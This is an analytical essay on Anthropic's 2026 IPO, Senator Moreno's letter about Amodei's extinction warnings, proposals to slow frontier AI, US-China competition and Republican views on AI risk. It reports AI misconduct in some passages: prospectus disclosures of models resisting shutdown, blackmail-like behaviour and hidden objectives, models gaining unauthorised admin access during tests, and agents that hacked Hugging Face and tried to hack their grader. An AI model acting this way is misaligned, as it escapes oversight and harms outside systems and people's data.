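The other specific danger is liability. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. Anthropic would then have to pay the claims itself, and its shareholders could lose their entire investment.

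Investors also face risks unrelated to rogue AI. Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, points to nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, most of which extend into the 2030s. Some of the computing agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, adds that a default on some obligations could trigger defaults on others. An investor worried about losing savings would do better to study these contracts than the extinction estimates.

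### Do the letter's figures hold up?

The valuation and revenue figures roughly agree. A valuation of $2 trillion at 42 times revenue implies revenue of about $48 billion a year. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives second-quarter revenue of more than $11.5 billion, which is more than $46 billion a year at the same rate.

Moreno's multiple probably came from the $47 billion run-rate that Anthropic gave in May. A run-rate is the revenue of a short recent period scaled up to a full year. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), published a month before the letter, divided $2 trillion by $47 billion and got 42.6. Moreno called the run-rate "revenue", which could lead a reader to think Anthropic had already earned that much in a year. It had not, because its second-quarter revenue was 14 times that of a year earlier. The multiple would have been higher than 42 if measured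 against the previous twelve months' revenue, so the loose wording did not help Moreno's case.

Moreno's figure soon went out of date in the other direction. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. At that rate, $2 trillion is 30 times annual revenue. Moreno could not have known this, because the quarter had ended only five days before he wrote.

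### Did Anthropic mislead investors?

The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to register its shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling them to the public. SEC rules require the prospectus, the main part of that filing, to discuss the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Courts weigh the probability of an uncertain event against the size of its effect, so an unlikely event can be material if it would do enough damage. Buyers can sue if the filing contains a material falsehood or is misleading because it omits a material fact. The SEC reviews whether the company has disclosed enough and does not rule on whether the shares are a good buy.

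These rules are hard to apply to extinction. The State of AI, a website, argued before the filing that they assume the worst outcome is financial, and that extinction was "either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error". One reason to favor the second view is that a risk that affects all assets equally does little to help a buyer choose among them. Anthropic's lawyers still had good reason to include it, because a lesser catastrophe would clearly be material, and leaving out a danger that the company's chief executive discusses on television would invite lawsuits.

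Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June. The full prospectus became public only on 26 October, three weeks after Moreno's letter, although Stan mentioned its warnings about government action on the day Moreno wrote. Ortutay (2026) found in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages cover risks. The prospectus of SpaceX, a rival in AI, used 38 of more than 250 pages. Mills counted 69,800 words of risk factors for Anthropic, compared with 15,600 for Meta.

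Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers did not build and run it with suitable safeguards. It also disclosed that:

- its models had shown behaviour resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down;
- its models were getting better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they were aligned might decline;
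- four models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' real systems during cybersecurity tests, and one of them had used a password it found to become an administrator, change settings and read someone's personal information.

Anthropic said it had found no evidence in those incidents that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

Anthropic's warnings about government action were just as direct. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned its views on safety might expose it to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. Anthropic listed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the possible return of export controls. It also described its court fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after the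 company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It told investors that its executives' statements had drawn criticism from "influential political figures", a description that fits Moreno's letter.

It is easier to argue that Anthropic toned down the danger than that it concealed it from buyers. Hubinger had written that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans, while the prospectus states that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders. Mowshowitz noted that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to look like a normal company. The wording hides who holds the belief and how strongly, so an investor who had read only the prospectus would be surprised by Hubinger's extinction estimate.

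If that is the fault, the remedy is a blunter warning. Moreno asked for the opposite shortly before Anthropic's IPO, when securities law limits how a company can promote itself so that buyers aren't won over before they have the facts. Anthropic announced its June filing in a few dry sentences and added that they were not an offer to sell anything. Amodei could still have talked about AI's benefits in general, but a speech weeks before the sale about how Claude would transform American life would have worried his lawyers more than another warning.

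Scherer's complaint about honesty was about the accounts. He argued that the SEC should block the sale, partly because nobody had formally audited Anthropic's 2026 results. Mowshowitz was less troubled, and thought it unrealistic to expect full third-quarter statements within 26 days of the quarter's end. He noted that the company had $131 billion on hand and had generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year, and he attributed a reported loss of about $80 billion to an accounting effect of its rising value. Still, audited figures would be a stronger basis for a trillion-dollar valuation, and nearly all of Anthropic's growth was recent.

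### Is it wrong to raise money for something this dangerous?

Disclosure protects people deciding whether to buy shares, but the danger extends to everyone else. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) says, "Investors can buy the upside. Nobody can buy out of the downside." An honest prospectus doesn't help someone who never wanted the shares and would die in the same catastrophe as the shareholders.

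Anthropic's defence is that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that the world is safer if some of the leading developers take the danger seriously, because they can do safety research on the strongest models and use their influence to push for rules. Its founders told prospective shareholders that they had started Anthropic "in large part to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". On this view, the share sale pays for the safety work, and if Anthropic dropped out, less careful companies would take its customers and staff.

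Critics answer that Anthropic is one of the companies speeding up the race. Just before the IPO, Nobel and Turing prize winners signed the MisAnthropic Statement, which declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, lists other signatories, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Beff Jezos, a leading voice of a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. People with such different views are unlikely to agree on what is wrong with Anthropic. Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, reports critics' more specific charge that the company had retreated on its promises about regulation.

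The safety campaigner Max Tegmark accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about AI that improves itself while boasting to investors that it was their "competitive advantage". The prospectus partly supports his accusation. According to Mowshowitz, using AI to build better AI is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't do this. Because Anthropic disclosed the plan in its prospectus, the plan is also less secret than Tegmark suggested.

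Anthropic's defence depends on whether its spending replaces what other developers would have spent or adds to it. If customers and investors would otherwise have gone to OpenAI, Anthropic's existence changes who leads the race but not its speed. If competition from Anthropic makes every company spend more and release models sooner, the danger arrives earlier for everyone. There is no way to test which is true, because nobody can observe the past five years without Anthropic. But Anthropic's computing commitments, which Mowshowitz put at roughly $800 billion, are very large for a company that is supposed to be moderating the race.

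Those commitments also make it more expensive to slow down, because a company that delays a model for a year still owes its minimum payments for computers. Public shareholders could add to the pressure. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes a hypothetical case in which analysts punish the company as "slow and too safe" when a rival releases something stronger. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Samuel Marks, the Anthropic researcher who had backed Coxon, said commercial pressure was already one reason companies kept pushing ahead.

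Anthropic has some protection against this. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated mission, in this case developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock as a result. Mowshowitz found that a special class of share lets the founders largely run the company indefinitely, so new shareholders cannot easily vote Amodei out for being cautious. But they can sell their shares, and a falling share price hurts employees paid partly in stock.

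At the Nasdaq opening bell on 19 November, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems were safe. He said the company would not bend to business or political pressure. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. If Mowshowitz was right, Amodei's promise went further than the prospectus for the shares he was selling. The test of that promise is whether Anthropic ever holds back a finished model while a competitor releases one.

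### Are the warnings marketing, or a bid for favourable rules?

Moreno assumed that talk of extinction conflicts with selling shares, but critics who suspect fear-based marketing think such talk helps sell them.

A reputation for worrying about AI is commercially useful to Anthropic. Ortutay observed that AI's enormous risk and potential together are in some ways the company's main selling point, and that it courts business customers by stressing safety. Semafor wrote that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House had improved its standing with the engineers it wants to hire.

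But the fear also hurts the company. Before the prospectus came out, Gizmodo cited a CNBC report that Anthropic would list public hostility to AI as a key risk to its business. In August, Amodei responded to criticism that his own messages were feeding that hostility. He conceded that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" and said the best reply would be "actually curing cancer". Even if the warnings were meant as advertising, they made people dislike the product and gave politicians reasons to regulate it.

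The prospectus is weak evidence of whether Anthropic's people believe their warnings, because companies list every risk their lawyers can think of to protect themselves against lawsuits. Voluntary statements by Anthropic's people are better evidence. Most of them seem sincere, and they also benefit from being seen that way.

In October 2025 the investor David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", according to Market Briefs' *Anthropic CEO Fires Back After Trump Officials Call Company "Fear-Mongers"* (2025). Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. An established company can afford compliance lawyers and safety tests that would bankrupt a start-up, so it may gain from rules that burden everyone. Gavin Baker of the investment firm Atreides Management later said people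 he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world.

Amodei replied, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?*, that well-designed rules can limit the power of the leading AI companies without harming competition or open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. That is true of some rules, such as a law that applies only above a high threshold of spending or capability, which would restrain Anthropic but not a ten-person start-up. Terry, in National Review, described Amodei as wanting his rules to cover every frontier AI company, Anthropic included. Some suspicion remains, because a newcomer would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious competitor. But anyone can check a bill's threshold, which is easier than establishing Amodei's motives.

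After Coxon resigned, Sacks also said the IPO "must be paused" until someone had investigated the researcher's claims. That fits poorly with his theory that the safety fears were only a strategy, because then there would have been little else to investigate.

### Elizabeth Warren's letter

On 27 October, the day after the prospectus became public, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts wrote to Amodei about the same share sale. Warren is the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, where Moreno also sits. Both worried about ordinary people's savings, but Moreno objected to the warnings, while Warren wanted to know the reasons for them. According to Direct Message News, she called for the dangers to be examined more closely before they became "intertwined with the public capital markets".

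According to 杨's summary, Warren asked whether Anthropic's safety controls were keeping up with its models' abilities and how going public would affect the risks. She also asked about spending commitments that Anthropic could not cancel, its dealings with the large technology companies that are its investors, suppliers and customers, and how much of its revenue growth came from customers without such ties. If Anthropic spends an investor's money on that investor's computing services, or the investor buys from Anthropic, revenue can look healthier than outside demand justifies.

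These questions are closer to what a saver needs to know than Moreno's question was. They also matter to people who never decide to buy the shares. Index funds hold whatever companies are in an index, so a very large company can end up in the retirement accounts of people who have never thought about it. Moreno's question assumed that Amodei was asking Americans to invest, but many may become shareholders this way without being asked.

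Anthropic was also considering reserving up to 20% of the offering for individual investors, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*. The article quotes a PitchBook analyst who called such money "less sensitive to price". Lower price sensitivity helps a seller but is not obviously good for the buyers.

Yang found no sign that Warren's letter delayed the sale. On 18 November she complained that Anthropic had failed to answer for the potential threat to retirements and "the entire financial system", and said that Trump's regulators were "asleep at the switch".

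### What happened when the shares went on sale

On 10 November, Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, which would value the company at up to $1.4 trillion, according to Morrow and Gold (2026) in *Anthropic to seek $1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO*. Demand was strong enough for Anthropic to sell 980 million shares above that range, at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its third-quarter revenue pace, which is roughly half the multiple in Moreno's letter.

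The shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17. Investors who had received shares at the offer price were up 17%, while anyone who bought at the opening price was down 13%. Small investors who had missed out on the offering were the most likely to have bought at the opening price.

The shares fell below $83 within a week, according to Thomas Terrats's Fortune article *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, or roughly $120, according to a later Fortune article. Amodei again urged Congress to regulate AI during that recovery, around the end of November. His remarks did not stop the price from rising, though the timing doesn't show that they caused the rise.

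We can't tell from the demand for the shares whether buyers believed the warnings. Someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy will happily buy. Someone who puts the chance at 10% might also buy, because no other investment would protect them from it and AI could be enormously profitable if it goes well.

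## Does warning about AI help China and hide its benefits?

Moreno also objected to Amodei's warnings on grounds of national security. He wrote that attention to worst-case outcomes could crowd out other matters, that AI can defend against the threats Amodei describes, and that managing its risks need not mean pausing development or giving up the American lead. Neither Stan nor 李 reports him explaining how a chief executive's gloomy remarks would help China. For that to follow, all of these have to be true:

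- warnings like Amodei's draw attention away from AI's benefits and its uses in defence;
- public fear leads Congress or the companies to slow American AI;
- China would not slow down as well;
- the American lead is small enough to lose, and losing it would be worse than the dangers of carrying on at the present speed.

Amodei himself expects China to carry on and thinks a Chinese lead would be dangerous. He designed his September proposal around those two beliefs.

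### What Amodei proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing the rate at which frontier models become more capable. He thought developers should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". Companies would take long enough over each new model to align and safeguard it, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. The evaluators examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.
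2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators and that Altman said OpenAI would too. Agreeing on the speed of development is harder, because rivals that jointly hold back their products may break antitrust law. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Within a week, Wallstreetcn reported an antitrust suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others of coordinating to slow the technology down.

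Amodei also said American companies should slow down by no more than their lead over "authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party". If they slowed more, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent. He added that even if the Chinese systems stayed under control, China could use them to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, replied that Amodei had no evidence that people in China were unconcerned about alignment, and that the founder of a tech company should not make diplomatic recommendations.

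The same worry about China explains why Amodei rejects a general pause. He wrote that the pause campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now thinks researchers could use the time well, so his main remaining objection is that China might not stop. On 7 December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei was keeping to the condition he had set in June, a verifiable global freeze that included China.

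### Chips

Amodei would give up some of the American lead, but he also wants to protect it. In the essay he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers outside China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted action against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers.

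Amodei had long held these views. In January 2026 he compared exporting AI chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Mishra, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Chips To China Is Like Selling Nukes*). In June he called for a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny adversaries access to them, according to The Decoder.

On 10 February Amodei was due to meet the Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls and includes Moreno. The meeting was private, so it is not clear how hard Amodei pressed the point there. But Rabello (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Meeting Senate Banking GOP on Tuesday*, relayed a description of him as an outspoken advocate of stronger export curbs. Moreno therefore had good reason to know, nearly eight months before his letter, that Amodei was a hawk on China.

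Chip controls would also help Anthropic commercially. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that the company competes with Chinese open-source models, and Shultz called distillation a commercial concern rather than a threat to national security. It can be both, because a Chinese company that copies Claude cheaply takes customers from Anthropic and also narrows the American lead.

### Where Moreno and Amodei agree

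Moreno and Amodei both want the United States to stay ahead, accept that frontier AI carries risks, and oppose a halt to development. Moreno writes about not giving up the American lead, and Amodei promises in his essay that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice it. On China, Amodei can sound like a Republican senator. In a 2025 article quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, he wrote that the government should be able to ensure that the country makes rapid progress and can "beat China".

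Amodei and Moreno disagree mainly about how fast AI development should go. Amodei thinks safety work is falling behind and that the United States should use part of its lead to let that work catch up. Moreno's remarks about the lead suggest that he would rather keep all of it.

Amodei and Moreno also disagree about what warnings are for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his November essay proposing legislation, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". He argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices developers and governments make. If so, a warning can make people safer by changing those choices. In his letter, Moreno treats the warnings mainly as a source of panic.

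Amodei took a harder line on chip exports than President Trump, who agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee that same month, Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, said that access to chips was the main thing the United States could control in keeping China from closing the gap (Chhabra, 2025). A senator concerned chiefly about China could have asked for tighter export controls with Amodei's support, but none of the three requests that 李 lists is about chips.

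### How much time does the American lead buy?

At the end of 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models were some months behind the leading American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The leading American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the gap may be wider than public models suggest. After the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make models at or near the frontier, but Moonshot and Alibaba now compete with DeepSeek for that place.

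Suppose the American lead is six months and both countries are progressing at the same speed. If American developers drop to half speed and China keeps its current speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after a year. By then the Americans will have delayed themselves by six months. A smaller slowdown would make the lead last longer, but the total delay by the time it disappeared would still be six months.

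More generally, if American progress runs at a fraction *r* of its present speed and Chinese progress at a larger fraction *c*, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(*c* − *r*) months. By then, the total American delay is (1 − *r*)*L*/(*c* − *r*) months. If China does not slow, *c* is 1 and the delay equals *L*, whatever *r* is.

This is a problem for Amodei's plan, because he hopes to gain "an extra year or two" and under his own rule a six-month lead allows only six months. Chip controls could add some of the missing time. If they cut China's progress to three quarters of its present speed while American developers worked at half speed, the lead would last two years and the Americans would gain a full year. Chinese developers might also slow down somewhat even without controls, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from.

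America's lead over China is larger in computing power than in models. In a May 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic called compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the American advantage in compute at ten to one and estimated that the safety rules campaigners had proposed would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. That is a good reply to the claim that testing and disclosure rules would make America lose the race. It doesn't settle the argument over deliberately slowing development, which would set America back much more than complying with such rules.

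Export controls also work better over a short period than a long one. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticised Anthropic's paper for assuming that transformative AI will arrive within two years, and therefore that only decisions made before then matter. If it takes ten years, China will have time to build up its own chip industry, and the controls give it a strong reason to do so.

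Moreno's argument has more support if the race is about whose AI the rest of the world uses. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argued that China already leads in open-weight models, and noted that the Chinese model Qwen had three billion downloads in six months. He thought Amodei's plan would discourage American competitors, because a developer cannot recall a model once anyone can download it. Downloads overstate the number of users, since automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, but three billion is still a sign of very wide use.

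Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asked what kind of lead matters. A better model does not produce better drones unless a country also has the factories, energy, minerals and engineers to build them. He also warned that a very large American lead could be dangerous. If Beijing thought American companies were about to gain a lead China could never close, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort while it still could. This objection applies to both Moreno and Amodei, who treat a bigger lead as safer.

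### Has fear slowed American AI?

There is little sign so far that the warnings have slowed American AI development. Congress had passed no law to slow frontier AI by early December, and Trump opposed slowing down. OpenAI said in August that it would slow work on its Astra model, but its reason was cybersecurity, and it decided this a month before Coxon's post. Voters could still push the next Congress into stricter measures, but Moreno's remedy might not do much to prevent that, because AI agents breaking into real companies would frighten people whether or not Amodei talked about the break-ins.

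China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Governments sometimes denounce things that benefit them, so the ministry's criticism is weak evidence that Amodei's plan would hurt China rather than help it. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to restrict its chips, computing power and models. This is a real difficulty, because the chip controls that give American companies time to slow down may make China less willing to slow down too.

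### Would China slow down too?

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI twice that autumn. After their September summit, the United States announced an AI dialogue between the two governments and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Moreno wrote his letter shortly afterwards.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement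 released after the talks.

None of these announcements commits either country to slowing development or letting the other inspect its laboratories, so it is still reasonable to assume that China would carry on. Amodei's own expectations are modest. He told CBS News that the two countries could probably agree to ban using AI to make weapons for bioterrorism.

Even so, Chinese developers pay some attention to safety. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This is evidence against the view that Chinese companies are racing ahead regardless of risk. But Moonshot gave up little capability, since the new model still scored far above the previous model's 33%, and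 the change did not address the risk of losing control of an AI system.

### Benefits and defence

Amodei opened his September essay with the benefits of AI. He wrote that it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father had died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Berkowitz's news report on the essay covers the rogue agents, the botnet and the slowdown, but not the cures. Moreno is therefore right that frightening claims can crowd out the benefits. In this case that happened in the coverage, though Amodei has given interviews for long enough to know which parts journalists will use.

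Moreno is also right that AI can defend against AI, and Anthropic provided one of the best examples. In April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected technology companies and maintainers of important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from general release. The aim was for them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

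Glasswing combined defence with the kind of public warning that Moreno dislikes. Anthropic announced that it had built a model with dangerous abilities, and it held the model back and gave defenders a head start. They needed one because the skills used to repair a system can also be used to break into it. The head start lasts only until somebody else releases an equally capable model, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released. This gives Moreno a good argument against pacing, because defenders would have less time to prepare if a slowdown let other developers catch up.

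Defence is easier against some threats than others. A software company can repair a flaw within days, though hospitals and power companies may take months to install the update. Developing and distributing a vaccine against an engineered virus would usually take longer. Against AI agents that have escaped human control, defenders would probably have to rely on other AI agents, which could fail in similar ways. Amodei wrote that the agents in the Hugging Face attack sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Developers would have to be confident that their defensive agents wouldn't do the same, which requires the alignment research that Amodei wants more time for.

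## Did other Republicans agree with Moreno?

Many Republicans agreed with parts of Moreno's letter, but the party was divided on AI. President Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and several senators suspected the companies of seeking favourable rules. Others took the warnings seriously, and a few wanted much stricter controls than any Moreno discussed. Moreno's position was between the president's and theirs, because he accepted that frontier AI carries risks but disliked how Amodei talked about them.

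There are no reports that anyone in the Trump administration asked for Moreno's letter or helped write it. 李 groups the letter with the views of Trump's camp. Stan traces Moreno's use of "super intelligence" to Trump's order, but using the term doesn't show that Moreno was acting for Trump.

### Trump and Sacks

On Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, Trump attacked the warnings in a series of posts on Truth Social. He wrote of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Edelson (2026) reported in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* that Trump also attacked Amodei by name. Trump wrote that Amodei was "now pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and that the administration had already stopped people like Amodei from doing bad or potentially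 bad things.

Trump's main reason was China, which he called the only party happy about the attacks on AI. He also thought new laws were unnecessary because the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

In the "hoax" post, which Solender (2026) covered in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". That question is hard to reconcile with the charge of regulatory capture popular among his allies. If strict rules would ruin Anthropic, Amodei was arguing against his own interest, which is usually a reason to believe someone.

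The administration was less united than the posts suggested. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) described a quiet split over whether to rein in AI. In May, the Office of the National Cyber Director drafted a plan that would have required the government to evaluate frontier models for 60 days and allowed it to block their release. According to a letter from Senators Warren and Blumenthal, summarised by 李, officials made the plan voluntary after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected.

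If that account is right, Anthropic resisted mandatory testing only months before its chief executive called for outside checks on the whole industry. That would have been a better example of inconsistency for Moreno to cite than the IPO. But the two senators were relying on press reports, and a company can object to one draft without opposing every mandatory test.

Trump's tone softened after the midterms. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The two remarks are compatible if the guardrails are voluntary or light. Trump now sounded closer to Moreno, though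 his description of the danger had changed more than his policy.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, did not soften his criticism of Anthropic. In October 2025 he accused the company of seeking regulatory capture and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups, according to Market Briefs. After Amodei published his proposals for federal legislation on 30 November 2026, Sacks repeated the charge, calling them "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). His objection differs from Trump's "hoax" claim because it would apply even if the danger were real, since a company can use a genuine risk to win rules that suit it.

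### Republicans who dismissed the warnings

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee on which Moreno sits, shared Sacks's suspicion. He told Raw Story (*'I'm not buying it'*, 2026) that the warnings looked like "rent-seeking by giant companies", meaning an attempt to profit from political favours. Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would sell later. Even so, he wanted them to focus their engineering on safety, but he opposed a slowdown because China was not slowing down.

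Twelve days before the letter, Senator Rick Scott of Florida made the argument closest to Moreno's. He said that when he was governor, businesses that asked him for regulation really wanted less competition. He added that if you have a family, "you shouldn't be building something that's going to kill ...". Like Moreno, Scott pointed to the gap between what AI executives say and what they do. Taken literally, though, his remark about family is an argument for stopping work, as Coxon had done.

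House Speaker Mike Johnson blamed the election calendar. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) quotes him as saying, 49 days before the vote, "A catastrophe is created, the media gets spun up." He insisted that Trump was calling only the predictions of doom a hoax. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports his view that companies "can self-police" and should slow down if they want to. He ruled out a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge over China.

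Johnson's position is less hostile to Amodei than it sounds. Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, and Johnson did not object to a voluntary slowdown. They disagreed about whether companies could slow down without government help. Doing so is difficult because a company that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors.

### Guardrails without a slowdown

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously. That is a large number to contradict a president of their own party on the record, but Congress has roughly 270 Republicans, and those who agreed with Trump had less reason to talk to reporters. The interviews show that Republicans disagreed with each other, but not which side was larger.

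Some of these Republicans shared Anthropic's fears about AI. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana spoke of "The Terminator risk", in which AI systems become something like an independent species and "no longer work for us". Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said that anyone telling Trump the risk was a hoax should look at what Anthropic and other leading companies had seen. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota gave a more political reason, calling Trump's stance "the least popular position in America".

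Some Republicans who took the danger seriously did not call for strict laws. Tillis thought the industry should first work out how to regulate itself, and Congress could then write some of those rules into law. Senate Majority Leader John Thune expected that "light touch" regulation would eventually be necessary. Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana told Fox News that some guardrails were reasonable but that "if we slowdown, China will win" (*AI safety scare sparks Cap Hill fight over guardrails*, 2026).

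Senator Jim Banks of Indiana had raised one of Amodei's main worries before Amodei's September essay. In June he asked the administration to consider the risk that AI might become able to improve itself without human intervention, and to include that risk in any voluntary testing, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). Banks praised Trump's new order on AI and cybersecurity as he made the request, so a Republican could discuss this risk without quarrelling with the president. It probably helped that he wrote to officials about testing rather than warning of catastrophe on television.

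### Hawley, Luna and Bannon

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri wanted AI companies to pay for the damage their systems cause. After agents built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face in July, he opened an investigation and sent Sam Altman 16 questions to answer by 1 October. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that he called the test that led to the attack "reckless".

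On 30 September, five days before Moreno's letter, Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents. He said Altman had declined to appear. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes Hawley's argument for liability, "if you break it, you pay for it". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that his call for new rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

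Hawley's argument doesn't depend on anyone's extinction estimate. Liability gives a company that fears a disaster a financial reason to prevent it, and a company that expects its agents to cause little damage should also expect to pay little compensation. Liability works well for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, where there is a victim to compensate. It is much less useful against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, but it could still push developers to fix the smaller failures that might lead to it.

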